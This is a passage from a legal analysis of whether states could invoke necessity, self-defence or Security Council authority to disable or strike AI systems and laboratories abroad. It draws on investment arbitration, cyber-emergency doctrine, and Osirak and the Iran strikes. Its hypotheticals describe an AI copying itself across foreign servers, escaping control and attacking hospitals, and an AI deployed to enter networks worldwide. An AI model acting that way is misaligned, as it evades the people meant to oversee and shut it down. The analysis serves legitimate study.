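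The review committees could annul an award only on narrow grounds, such as a tribunal exceeding its powers. The CMS committee objected that the tribunal had treated Article XI and Article 25 as the same test. If Article XI covers a measure, the treaty's protections do not apply to it and there is no breach. Article 25 matters only when there is a breach to defend. The committee thought the tribunal had made a serious legal error in confusing the two, but that it had no power to correct it. The Sempra committee annulled an award over much the same mistake.

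The Enron committee was concerned that the tribunal had relied on an economist's opinion that Argentina had other options, without first deciding what "the only way" means in law. For example, the tribunal had not decided whether an alternative counts if it is much less likely to work or would break another obligation. If any conceivable alternative defeats the plea, a government dealing with an economic crisis will almost never succeed, because some economist can always suggest a different policy. The Continental Casualty tribunal avoided this problem by relying on Article XI. It borrowed a test from trade law, asking whether Argentina had a reasonably available alternative that would have worked, and ordered Argentina to pay only about $2.8 million.

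Sloane criticises the LG&E tribunal in particular for using Article 25, which the Commission completed in 2001, to interpret a treaty that the two governments had signed ten years earlier. Sloane also criticises its decision that the investors must bear their own losses, since Article 27 leaves compensation open and nothing in Article XI expressly removes it. The first criticism is convincing, but the second is less certain because, on the CMS committee's reading, a measure covered by Article XI does not breach the treaty, so the investor may have no claim under it.

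### Is the doctrine sound?

The disagreement over Argentina supports Sloane's broader argument that the modern plea has little historical support and is open to abuse. He reviewed the precedents in the Commission's commentary and found no international tribunal that had upheld a plea of necessity on the merits before the 21st century. The early incidents concerned a state's survival in war or rebellion. In 1832, for example, Portugal seized British property to feed troops who were putting down an uprising. The British government's legal adviser said that Portugal could override a treaty protecting the property if its safety, or even its existence, depended on the seizure.

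In 1912, arbitrators rejected the Ottoman Empire's defence that its finances excused its late payment of war compensation to Russia. They reasoned that finding about six million francs would not have endangered the empire's existence. Article 25 requires only a threat to an "essential interest", and Sloane thinks the Ottomans would probably have had a good defence under that looser test.

The environmental precedents are weaker still. In 1893 Russia banned seal hunting in part of the high seas to save the seals from extermination, and called the ban an "absolute necessity". Sloane doubts that the minister who wrote those words was making a legal claim of necessity.

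Courts have since treated the rule as settled, but the support for it is circular. In 1997 the International Court of Justice declared the plea part of customary law, citing only the Commission's draft article. In 2001 the Commission cited that judgment to support the final version of the article. As late as 1990, an arbitral tribunal in a dispute between New Zealand and France had called the Commission's proposal "controversial".

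The fear that states will abuse necessity predates the Articles. When Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, Chancellor Bethmann-Hollweg told parliament that "necessity knows no law". While the Commission was drafting the Articles, Mongolia objected that it is difficult to balance one state's interests against international obligations, and warned that states might abuse this balancing. Sloane develops this objection. International law mostly lacks two advantages that let a criminal court decide which of two evils was the lesser: a legislature has already ranked many of the values involved, and defendants cannot refuse to appear.

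He gives the example of a country that diverts a flooding river to save itself $4 million in damage and causes $4 billion downstream. Article 25 plainly rules out a plea of necessity in this case, but he doubts that this would stop any government. He argues that the real question is who should pay. He suggests treating necessity as an excuse that suspends an obligation but normally requires full compensation afterwards, though a tribunal could adjust the amount.

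James Crawford, who led the Commission's work in its last years, defended the plea, replying that experience did not bear out the fears of abuse. Ago thought necessity was too deeply rooted to abolish and would return in some other form if lawyers rejected it. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, argues that the plea has a stronger pedigree than critics allow and works as a "safety valve". On this view, states would break the law openly in a crisis if they had to keep every obligation whatever the consequences, so it is better for the law to allow limited exceptions under strict conditions.

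Sloane is right that the 19th-century precedents are weak, but that matters less than it did in 2001. Courts, tribunals and governments have now used Article 25 for a generation, and a state that pleads it today will not lose on that ground. The record before tribunals is fairly reassuring about abuse, since most pleas have failed. In 2004, for instance, the International Court of Justice was not convinced that building the West Bank wall along the chosen route was the only way for Israel to protect its security. But that record covers only the disputes that reached a court, and the worst abuses may not be among them.

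### Who decides, and when

A government that faces a sudden danger cannot ask an international court to approve its plea in advance. It has to apply the conditions itself, using the evidence it has at the time, and it will inevitably favour its own interests. Sloane calls the plea self-judging beforehand, though not afterwards. A tribunal that reviews the decision asks whether the evidence reasonably available at the time established the peril, so the government does not lose merely because later research showed that it was wrong. The government does need a record of what it knew and which alternatives it considered.

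The review can take many years. Hungary suspended its works in 1989 and learned in 1997 that it had no defence, and the two countries then failed to agree on how to carry out the judgment. Enron's dispute over measures from 2002 was still before a committee in 2010. A tribunal can still award money or declare that a duty applies, but by then the other state has lived with the consequences for years.

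Often no court rules on a claim of necessity, because one of the states has not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In March 1995 Canadian officials boarded and seized the *Estai*, a Spanish fishing vessel, on the high seas about 245 miles from the Canadian coast. Canada said this was necessary to stop overfishing of Greenland halibut. Spain sued at the International Court of Justice, but Canada had excluded disputes of this kind when it accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1994. In 1998 the Court ruled that it could not hear the case.

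Negotiators had already settled the dispute in April 1995, when Canada agreed to release the ship and stop applying its new rules to Spanish and Portuguese vessels. Both sides reserved their legal positions. The European Community backed Spain in the talks. A weaker state without that support might have failed to get either a judgment or the return of its ship.

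## Would the threat of an AI catastrophe meet that test?

In variant 2, an AI system is copying itself onto servers in state B, and B refuses to help. Suppose A breaks into the servers over the internet and disables them, without using armed force. A's defence would depend on Article 25. The closest situation that governments and scholars have studied in detail is a cyber emergency, in which a state must quickly stop an attack that runs through computers abroad.

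### An attack on a pipeline

Lahmann (2023), in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, gives a fictional example. Norwegian technicians notice violent pressure swings in a pipeline that brings gas ashore from the North Sea. They estimate that the pressure will exceed what the pipe can bear within hours. If it bursts, gas will run short at the start of winter and a huge amount of methane will escape. Specialists find malicious software in the control systems and trace it to a server near Moscow. They cannot tell who owns the server, but they think they could destroy it with malicious software of their own.

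Norway would struggle to justify this as a countermeasure, because it would have to show that Russia had broken an obligation. Self-defence requires an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about whether a private group acting alone can commit one. The plea of necessity avoids both problems, because it depends on the danger, not on who caused it. Lahmann expects it to be most useful to smaller states, which often lack the surveillance networks to identify an attacker quickly.

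This advantage may matter even more with AI. A cyberattack normally has a person or a government behind it that investigators might eventually find. An AI system that spreads on its own may have no hostile state behind it, as with the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so A could investigate for months without finding one.

However, Variant 2 is also harder than the pipeline case because A knows that the system is copying itself but has no measurement from which to estimate what it will do next. Norway's technicians can watch the pressure and estimate when the pipe will fail.

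### What governments have said

A needs the plea only if disabling the servers breaks an obligation to B. According to the legal publication Lawfare, France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access to computer systems on another state's territory is unlawful, whatever its effects. The African Union adopted this position for 55 states, which have mostly been targets of such operations. Britain treats sovereignty as a guiding principle, not as a rule that a cyber operation can break. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports that most NATO members would object to substantial damage but not to negligible effects. A should therefore expect to need a defence, at least if the shutdown does lasting damage. (Some experts would also call permanent damage a use of force, which brings in stricter rules.)

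Several governments have publicly accepted that a state may plead necessity in a cyber emergency. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research centre in Estonia, collects their statements in *Plea of necessity*.

| State | What its government added to the general rule |
|---|---|
| Netherlands (2019) | The electricity grid, water supply and banking system are essential interests. Losing almost the whole internet might justify a plea, but inconvenience would not |
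| France (2019) | The plea may cover a response to a cyberattack too small to count as an armed attack, if the response stays peaceful |
| Germany (2021) | The more important the interest, the less grave the peril has to be. A state may act before it knows who is responsible |
| Norway (2021) | A state may disrupt an attack that runs through a third country's computers, even if this violates that country's sovereignty |
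| Sweden (2022) | The plea applies to cyber operations but will rarely be available |
| Czech Republic (2024) | The evidence reasonably available at the time must clearly establish the peril. The damage need not be physical |

Japan and Switzerland accepted the plea in more general terms in 2021. Belgium published a position on cyber operations in 2025, and Slovenia did so in 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery, a survey by the lawyers Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu found that 17 of NATO's 32 members had issued national positions by early 2026, while ten more were covered only by a European Union declaration of November 2024. Kasper and Veersalu include a "narrow" plea of necessity among the responses that allies recognise, but warn that a government's silence on a point does not mean it agrees.

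These statements help A because they show that governments accept the necessity plea in computer network emergencies. But they state principles about hostile cyber operations, and none of the eight passages that CCDCOE quotes mentions AI. A government could accept Norway's right to stop an attack on a pipeline without accepting A's right to stop an AI system that has not attacked anyone.

### An essential interest in grave peril

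A should have little trouble naming an essential interest if it fears for its hospitals, its power supply or its people's lives. But calling an interest essential does not make it so. Arimatsu and Schmitt point out in *The Plea of Necessity* (2021) that a port may be essential to a country that imports its food by sea but not to one that imports it by road. By the same reasoning, A would have a weak claim if it mainly wanted to protect its companies' lead over B's.

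The peril must also be grave. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, says it must threaten to destroy the interest or leave it largely unable to function. Human extinction would qualify, and so would the collapse of a national power grid.

Germany's sliding scale describes how severe the harm must be, so it does not by itself let A act on weak evidence when the stakes are high. Arimatsu and Schmitt treat likelihood as a separate part of gravity and say that the threat must be objectively likely or already under way. The institute in variant 2 has shown that the system is copying itself, but not that the copies will probably do catastrophic harm.

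### About to happen, or the last chance to prevent it?

In ordinary speech, an imminent danger is one about to happen. In the Hungarian dam case, the International Court of Justice accepted that a more distant danger could also count as imminent, provided it was just as certain and inevitable. Arimatsu and Schmitt conclude that a state with reliable intelligence of a severe cyberattack may be entitled to act long before the attack if it has good reason to think it will have no later opportunity.

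Some governments have made a similar argument about self-defence, which lawyers call the "last window of opportunity" argument. The Tallinn experts thought such a last window also satisfies the imminence requirement for necessity. Their example was a state that learns from reliable intelligence that a private group will launch a devastating cyber operation, and that may lose its chance to prevent it by waiting.

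For AI, the two readings can lead to opposite answers. Suppose that on Monday the system runs on 20 servers in B. A could disable them all in an afternoon, but the system has not yet harmed anyone. By Friday it has attacked several hospitals and runs on 50,000 machines in 30 countries. If imminent means "about to happen", A's plea is weak on Monday and strong on Friday, when it's probably too late to stop the system. If imminent means that this is the last chance to prevent the harm, A may have a case on Monday.

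A still has a lot to prove under the last-chance reading. The Tallinn experts assumed that the state already knew an attack was coming and was uncertain only about when it could still be stopped. A does not know on Monday that any attack is coming. It also has to show that Monday is its last chance, although nobody can say in advance how many copies would put the system beyond control.

This is even harder if A fears a research project rather than a system that has already escaped. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* observes that plans to stop dangerous AI projects by threat or sabotage assume that outsiders can recognise some level of AI progress and intervene in time. If they cannot, a worried government might sincerely believe every month that this is its last chance to act.

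Borrowing the last-chance argument from the law of self-defence also raises a difficulty, because self-defence is normally a response to an attacker. A state that pleads necessity may be harming a state that has done nothing wrong, which is a reason to demand stronger evidence.

### A warning that is right 15% of the time

Suppose governments test 10,000 AI systems they suspect of escaping human control. One in 100 is a true catastrophe in progress. The test detects 90% of the true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

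| | True catastrophe | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No warning | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 warnings are right, or about 15%. The calculation for a single warning is:

0.01 × 0.90 ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.154

The test is fairly good, but most of its warnings are false because harmless systems far outnumber dangerous ones, so even a 5% error rate produces hundreds of false alarms. If 1 in 10 suspected systems would really cause a catastrophe, two-thirds of the same test's warnings would be correct. A government can't know which of these two cases is closer to the truth, because it has no past AI catastrophes to count.

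Suppose that a catastrophe does 1,000 units of harm, and that disabling the servers does 10 units of harm and always works. If A ignores a warning, the expected harm is 0.154 × 1,000, or about 154 units. If A acts, the harm is 10 units. So A should act on the warning, even though it is probably wrong. With this test, acting is better whenever the catastrophe would be more than 6.5 times as harmful as the intervention.

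A tribunal would probably still reject A's plea, because there was only a 15% chance that a catastrophe was in progress. No court has set a percentage, but 15% is far from "certain and inevitable" and also falls short of Arimatsu and Schmitt's lower standard of "objectively likely".

A's best reply would be that the peril is the risk itself, not the eventual disaster. The word "peril" can mean this, since someone who plays Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers is plainly in peril, and faces roughly the same odds. But Hungary could also point to a risk, and the International Court of Justice held that imminence requires far more than possibility. A would need to persuade the court to treat a catastrophic possibility differently from an ordinary one.

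#### The cost of false alarms

If governments acted on all 585 warnings, they would disable 495 harmless systems, more than five for every catastrophe they stopped. The interventions would do 5,850 units of harm and prevent 90,000, so the policy still looks justified on these numbers.

That calculation assumes that other states don't change their behaviour. After a few false alarms, B might hide its data centres, stop sharing test results or retaliate. If secrecy cut the share of impending catastrophes that the test catches from 90% to 50%, only about 9% of warnings would be right. B might also mistake a break-in for the start of a war. Acting on a warning would no longer be worthwhile if it had more than about a 14% chance of causing a disaster as bad as the one A feared.

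A could greatly improve its position by running a second test. If that test were equally accurate and fully independent, it would again flag 81 true cases and about 25 false ones among the 585 flagged systems. A system flagged by both tests would be a true case about 77% of the time. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because two tests of the same kind of AI would probably make some of the same mistakes. The second test would also take time and miss nine more true cases.

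### Should states relax the requirement for AI?

The argument for relaxing the imminence requirement is that a state that responds too late to an oil spill can act sooner next time, but no state could learn from human extinction. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the precautionary principle, often used in environmental law, to this problem. Under this principle, governments should not delay preventive measures merely because the science is uncertain, if delay could have irreversible consequences. They accept that scientists disagree about the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but argue that it is not zero and that states therefore have a legal duty to regulate AI.

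A's lawyers might go further and argue that if uncertainty does not excuse a state from regulating AI, it should not prevent a state from protecting itself against AI. This would stretch the principle a long way, because a duty to take precautions does not entitle A to violate another state's rights. A state can usually regulate companies on its own territory without breaching any obligation, but a break-in on B's territory violates B's rights.

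The main objection is that a relaxed test would license almost any intervention. Extinction is so bad that even a tiny chance of it can outweigh the harm of a break-in, so every advanced data centre would become a possible target. Two states could each sabotage the other's laboratory for the same reason, and each could claim that the other's sabotage might set off the catastrophe. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) recounts a prediction that powerful states would threaten to sabotage AI projects they perceived as imminent threats to their survival. Governments may well behave that way, but their perception of a threat is not enough under Article 25.

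Governments also seem quite willing to plead necessity under the existing test. *The use and abuse of necessity and black swans* (Blackman, 2011) quotes an abstract in which Sloane notes that recorded pleas in the previous three decades appeared to outnumber those in the three centuries before.

The better compromise is to relax the timing requirement but keep the standard of evidence. A could then act on Monday, before the system had harmed anyone, if it could show what the system was able to do, what it was trying to do and why a later shutdown would fail. A strange pattern of copying would not be enough. The drawback is that some real catastrophes may not produce such evidence in time. A government that faces one might have to act anyway, admit that it broke the law and pay for the damage.

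### Is disabling the servers the only way?

Most pleas of necessity that reach a court or tribunal fail because the state had another option. The act must be the state's only option, and as James Crawford put it, "here 'only' means 'only'". Before interfering with B's servers, A could protect its own networks, offer B the evidence, approach the data centre's owner or ask B's allies to apply pressure. It might also persuade the developer to shut the system down.

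Lahmann would expect a state to have an emergency plan ready that starts with purely defensive steps, such as patching software or disconnecting the affected part of a network, and moves to intrusive ones only if those fail. If the state follows its plan openly, Lahmann would give it the benefit of the doubt even if experts later find that a milder step would have worked. This would partly correct for hindsight bias, the tendency of judges who know how a crisis ended to overestimate what the government could have known.

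A defensive step available to A defeats its plea only if the step would remove the danger. Blocking all traffic from B's servers may protect A's hospitals for a day, but the system could still reach them through a third country.

A would normally also have to notify B and ask for its help. Lahmann makes an exception where a request would be futile or counterproductive. A might want to invoke that exception because the AI system could read officials' messages or the developer could move the copies, but if A acts without warning, it loses its best chance to discover that it is wrong. In variant 2, B has already refused, which helps A's case unless B had good reason to doubt the institute's report and refused because of it. Even within one country, people can find it hard to agree on evidence about an AI system, as the dispute over the June 2026 order showed. A should therefore offer B a joint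 inspection before treating the refusal as final.

Most of the Tallinn experts thought that a state cannot plead necessity if another state offers a lawful solution, but a minority would consider only what the endangered state could do itself. Truby has proposed a UN-backed plan with agreed shutdown measures, according to a summary by the NUS Centre for International Law. If governments adopted such a plan, A would have to use it or explain why it could not.

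The shutdown must also be capable of working. The legal scholars Federica Paddeu and Michael Waibel have criticised tribunals for treating each measure in a complex crisis separately, since no single measure is ever the only way out of an economic collapse. Lahmann thinks this criticism matters less for cyber emergencies, which usually have a single source, such as the server near Moscow. A self-copying AI system is more like the economic crisis. If it runs in 30 countries, disabling B's servers might be only part of a solution, and a tribunal should judge the whole plan.

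A does not need to be certain of success. Arimatsu and Schmitt suggest asking what a reasonable state would do in the same circumstances. If two methods are about equally likely to work, A must choose the one that harms other states least. So if disconnecting the servers for a few days is enough, A should do that rather than erase them.

### A state that helped to create the danger

B's lawyers could also argue that A had contributed substantially to the peril if A's government had subsidised the developer, waived safety rules to win a race and sold B the chips that now run the copies. A might answer that it raced only because B was racing too. That may be true, but Article 25 contains no exception for competition, and neither state could plead necessity if both had contributed substantially.

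The law is less clear when a government merely failed to regulate. The Tallinn experts thought that a state could still plead necessity after failing to protect its own computer systems. Lahmann disagrees, at least about complete negligence, because governments have repeatedly agreed that responsible states should take basic security measures. Paddeu and Waibel would bar the plea only if there was some fault as well as a causal link. Lahmann thinks this would protect poorer states, which may be vulnerable through lack of money rather than carelessness.

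If tribunals applied Lahmann's approach to AI, a government that had required safety tests and inspected its laboratories could still plead necessity if an AI escaped, but one that had ignored repeated warnings probably could not. If states have a duty to regulate AI, as Druzin and colleagues argue, a state would find it harder to call its inaction blameless. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that even good aims, such as medical research or national defence, could not justify AI development that ended in human extinction.

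The contribution rule could make it harder for the states best equipped to stop a dangerous AI system to plead necessity. Those states are likely to be the ones that built the most advanced AI, so they are more likely to have contributed to the danger. A small state with no AI industry could plead necessity more easily but might have no means of acting.

The small state could ask an ally for help. In Lahmann's pipeline example, Norway lacks the code it needs to enter the server, but the United States has it. Lahmann argues that the United States could not rely on Norway's emergency to destroy the server itself, because only the state in danger should be able to plead necessity. Whether the United States could give Norway the code depends on whether necessity is a justification or only an excuse. Under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible for knowingly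 helping another only if the act is wrongful.

Lahmann finds both readings reasonable but thinks the text of the Articles favours allowing help. For AI, this would let a state that contributed to the danger supply the tools to a partner that did not. The arrangement is useful if the partner itself makes the decision. If the supplying state chooses the targets and runs the operation, it is acting for itself, and its contribution to the danger counts against it again.

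### Disabling dangerous AI everywhere

In variant 4, A releases its own advanced AI to disable dangerous systems around the world. This stabilizing deployment would probably breach obligations to dozens of states, and A would have to justify it to each of them. A could easily name an essential interest, since the survival of humanity is an interest of the international community as a whole. Most of the other conditions would be harder to meet than in variant 2.

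A's system might enter power grids, hospitals and military networks in countries that have no dangerous AI. Serious disruption to these would impair those countries' essential interests. Arimatsu and Schmitt treat such impairment as an absolute limit, so on their view the necessity plea would fail even if the danger to A were far greater than the harm to others. A would have a stronger case under the International Law Commission's commentary, which describes weighing the interests against each other.

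A could also argue that it cannot impair a country's essential interests by saving that country from extinction. This argument is fairly convincing if a hospital's computers pause for a minute while A's system removes a copy. It is much less convincing if A's system stays in a country's military network, because that country would lose control of its own defence. And if A ended up governing what other peoples could do with their computers, those peoples might invoke the right to self-determination, which necessity can never override.

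The "only way" condition would also be hard to meet. Like a laboratory's pivotal act, the deployment would probably take months to prepare, and A could use that time to negotiate or propose a joint operation. The deployment might also fail. In a preliminary analysis of how to counter a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, the researcher Michael Vermeer concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that sudden action by one state would be risky and probably insufficient. A would also have to explain how it acquired an AI powerful enough to enter the world's computers without contributing to the race that made such systems dangerous.

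A much narrower deployment would have a better chance of meeting the test. Suppose several independent laboratories confirm that one identifiable system is spreading and attacking hospitals. A warns every government it can reach and releases a tool that disables only copies of that system, records each machine it enters and deletes itself after 48 hours. A country that could clean its own machines in time should be allowed to do so. For the other countries, A might meet the conditions, provided the tool stopped after 48 hours. If it did not, A would have no defence for anything the tool did after the danger had passed.

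## Could a state lawfully use force against AI development abroad?

If state A bombs the data centre in state B instead of hacking it, A probably cannot rely on necessity, because under Article 26 of the Articles on State Responsibility that plea cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm such as the ban on aggression. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter also prohibits states from using or threatening force against each other. The law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, list three exceptions: the affected state consents, the Security Council authorises force under Chapter VII, or a state acts in self-defence under Article 51. If necessity were a fourth exception, a state that could not show self-defence would plead necessity instead.

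A minority of lawyers would let necessity cover minor uses of force. They argue that the peremptory norm is the ban on aggression, and that a brief raid that kills nobody may not be serious enough to count as aggression. Support for this use of necessity revived after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when lawyers debated strikes on terrorists in countries that had not themselves attacked anyone. The wording of Article 26 leaves some room for the minority's argument. But the Articles on State Responsibility deal with self-defence separately, in Article 21, and accept it only if it conforms to the Charter. It would be odd to set that condition and then let a state avoid it by pleading necessity.

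### When may a state defend itself?

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that an armed attack is a use of force that is serious in its scale and effects (Roscini, 2026, *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*). The United States instead treats any use of force as an armed attack.

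Lawyers also disagree about how early a state may respond. The classic formula comes from an incident in 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Supporters of anticipatory self-defence, meaning force against an attack that is about to begin, usually rely on this formula. Opponents reply that Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defence only if an armed attack "occurs", which they say excludes attacks that have not yet begun.

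Roscini leaves that dispute open, but would require an imminent attack to be unavoidable and so close that there is no time for anything except force. Roscini sees no basis for preventive self-defence, against an attack that is merely possible, in Article 51 or in what states generally do and accept as law. After 2001, President George W. Bush's administration claimed a right to act against threats before they had fully formed. A government that wanted to bomb a foreign AI laboratory would need to rely on something like that doctrine.

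Force used in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. A state need not first try peaceful measures that would plainly fail. Most scholars judge proportionality by what it takes to stop the attack, not by the damage the attack has done. The state must report its action to the Security Council immediately and stop if the Council takes effective measures of its own.

### The bombing of Osirak

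On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. Israel claimed self-defence, arguing that Iraq meant to use the reactor for nuclear weapons. Twelve days later the UN Security Council, in Resolution 487 (1981), condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter. All 15 members, including the United States, voted for the resolution.

The Council noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections of all its nuclear activities, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found the inspections satisfactory. Israel had not joined the treaty. The Council affirmed Iraq's right to peaceful nuclear development, said Iraq was entitled to redress, and warned that the attack endangered the whole inspection system.

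A state that opened its data centres to international inspectors would have a complaint similar to Iraq's if another state bombed those data centres. The parallel is weaker for an uninspected laboratory, but the Council did not suggest that Israel's strike would have been lawful without the inspections. It also imposed no penalty on Israel, so Osirak is better evidence that the law prohibits such strikes than that states are punished for them.

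### The strikes on Iran

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, military sites, commanders and scientists, and nine days later the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Israel told the Security Council that Iranian attacks were imminent and that this was the last window of opportunity to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. It also said it was already in an armed conflict with Iran, which had fired missiles at it in 2024. The United States said it was defending Israel.

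The claim of imminence was weak. Early that year, American intelligence agencies had reported that Iran was at least a year from fitting a warhead to a missile and had not decided to build one. The claim of an existing conflict was stronger, but A could not make it because A has no conflict with B. At the Security Council, only Israel clearly supported the American strikes, while China, Russia, Pakistan, Algeria and others doubted or denied that they were lawful. According to the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, a group of UN human rights experts called the attacks a "blatant act of aggression".

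The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, with an even weaker legal case. Hamilton (2026), in *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran*, called the strikes an "unequivocal violation" of the Charter. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye that no Iranian attack was imminent even on the broadest understanding of the word.

Many governments judged the strikes on Iran less harshly than the lawyers did. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) records that Canada and Australia supported the strikes, while Germany, Japan and the Netherlands avoided judging their legality. Spain and Italy rejected them as unlawful, and the African Union condemned both the strikes and Iran's response. The article suggests that governments that didn't condemn the strikes may have thought them "illegal but legitimate", as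 many thought NATO's intervention in Kosovo was, or may be reviving the 19th-century right of self-preservation, which let a state set aside the law to survive. It considers that revival highly problematic because any state could abuse the right.

A right of self-preservation would easily cover fear of human extinction, and every government could invoke it against every other. But the tolerance shown to the attackers in 2026 owed a lot to Iran's reputation and its killing of thousands of protesters that January. State A could not expect the same tolerance if it bombed a laboratory in a respected democracy. Tolerance also does not change the law. In Vidmar's terms, a government that calls a strike illegal but legitimate is offering an excuse rather than a justification.

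### Can a training run be an armed attack?

International law places few limits on what a state may develop in peacetime. *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin, 2025) finds "glaring inadequacies" in how the Charter and other bodies of law regulate military preparation with disruptive technologies. That gap makes AI research hard to stop by legal means, but it does not make the research an attack. Corn and Jensen concluded that China's AI development was "extremely unlikely" to amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack against the United States.

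| What is happening in B | Could A claim self-defence? |
|---|---|
| A company trains a powerful model to sell | No |
| The army trains a model that might one day give B military dominance | Almost certainly not, because preparing weapons is not an attack |
| B has decided to use a finished system to cripple A's power grid within days | Perhaps, if anticipatory self-defence is lawful and A can prove B's decision |
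| A system running in B is shutting down A's hospitals and people are dying | This may well be an armed attack, but A must still show who is responsible |

Someone convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone might argue that the training run is itself the attack, because nobody could stop the system once it existed. Roscini cites the term "interceptive" self-defence for action against an attack that has begun but has not yet done damage, such as a missile in flight. Experts disagree about what a training run will produce, so it is a weaker case for interceptive self-defence than a missile, whose effects are known.

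To show that an attack is imminent, a state normally needs clear evidence that the other state intends to strike. A laboratory that loses control of its AI system has no such intent. Some lawyers hold that an armed attack does not require hostile intent, so an AI system could carry one out by accident. This view makes sense once the harm has begun. If the harm is still in the future and nobody intends it, the threatened state has only a forecast to justify using force.

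A's lawyers would probably also cite the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the Court could not rule out that using them would be lawful when a state's survival was at stake. But that passage is about how a state may defend itself in extreme circumstances, and it does not remove the requirement that there be an armed attack.

In the last case in the table, A might rely on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, which lets a state that has been attacked by an armed group use force against the group on another state's territory if that state is unwilling or unable to stop it. Many governments and scholars reject the doctrine. Terranova (2023) applies it to AI and suggests dropping the word "unable", which would protect countries that lack the technical means to deal with a dangerous system. In variant 2, B looks unwilling because it has refused to help. But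 the doctrine only lets A pursue an attacker across a border, and a system that is copying itself but has harmed nobody is not yet an attacker.

Copies of the AI in other countries would raise a further legal difficulty. *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Opinio Juris, 2026) stresses that self-defence permits force only against whoever carried out the armed attack. During the 2026 war, Iran struck a gas complex in Abu Dhabi and a hotel in Dubai, and the article calls these strikes indefensible because the United Arab Emirates had not attacked Iran. State A would have the same problem if it bombed a country whose only connection to the danger was a rented server.

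### Asking the Security Council

Under Chapter VII, the Security Council can act once it identifies a threat to the peace, even if there has been no armed attack and the threat is neither military nor deliberate. In 2014 it described the Ebola outbreak in West Africa as a threat to international peace and security. It could make the same finding about an AI system, order the state where the system is being developed to shut it down, impose sanctions and, if these measures failed, authorise force. This procedure suits AI much better than self-defence does, because the Council can respond to a danger that nobody intended.

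A resolution would be hard to pass. It needs the votes of nine of the Council's 15 members and no veto from the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Neither is likely to approve an attack on its own laboratories. The Council might still act against a smaller country's project, or against an escaped system that all five considered a threat. If the Council did not act, even because of a veto, A would gain no new right to use force.

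### A treaty that authorises force

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an international moratorium on frontier AI development and said its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as MIRI recounts. A draft treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, puts this idea into legal form. The treaty would ban artificial superintelligence, which *Article II* defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

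*Article XII* would let a member state take "Protective Actions", including military ones, on "credible evidence" that somebody is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty or is about to. Non-members could be targets too. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the state should first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. The treaty's Executive Council would review each action afterwards.

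The draft's argument for force is that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every state, that Article 51 recognises a right of self-defence, and that the speed and scale of the danger may require states to act first. Consent provides a second basis for force between members, who promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action or treat it as aggression. Force with the affected state's consent does not breach Article 2(4), but a government that consented years ago may well object when another member uses force, and lawyers dispute whether the earlier consent would still count.

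A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not consented to it. The legal case for using force against a non-member therefore depends entirely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, and citing Article 51 in a treaty does not widen it. If the treaty and the Charter conflict, the Charter prevails. *Article II* adds a presumption that unauthorised development above the treaty's limits aims at superintelligence. Members can agree to that among themselves, but applying it to a non-member would mean treating the breach of a computing limit that state never accepted as proof of a deadly threat.

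"Credible evidence" is also a low standard for starting a war. The test in the earlier false-alarm example might well meet it, even though most of its warnings were wrong. The state that wants to act would judge the evidence, and the review would come after the attack. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* points to a separate process for settling disputes, which should reduce unnecessary Protective Actions, but only the treaty's members commit to it.

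Yudkowsky and Soares respond to some of these worries in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website. They expect governments that understand the danger to join the treaty, and those that don't to fear defying a coalition of great powers. To prevent miscalculation, they want the coalition to say clearly that it would use force. They argue that if force became necessary, saving humanity would justify limited military action, or even a war if the other state escalated. They cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. The strike shows that a state may be willing to act this way, but it is a poor legal precedent, and a larger war followed within nine months.

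The coalition they imagine, made up of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, could take a better legal route by asking the Security Council to authorise force under Chapter VII. It includes four of the Council's five permanent members, so if its governments agreed, they would need only France's acquiescence and enough votes from the elected members.

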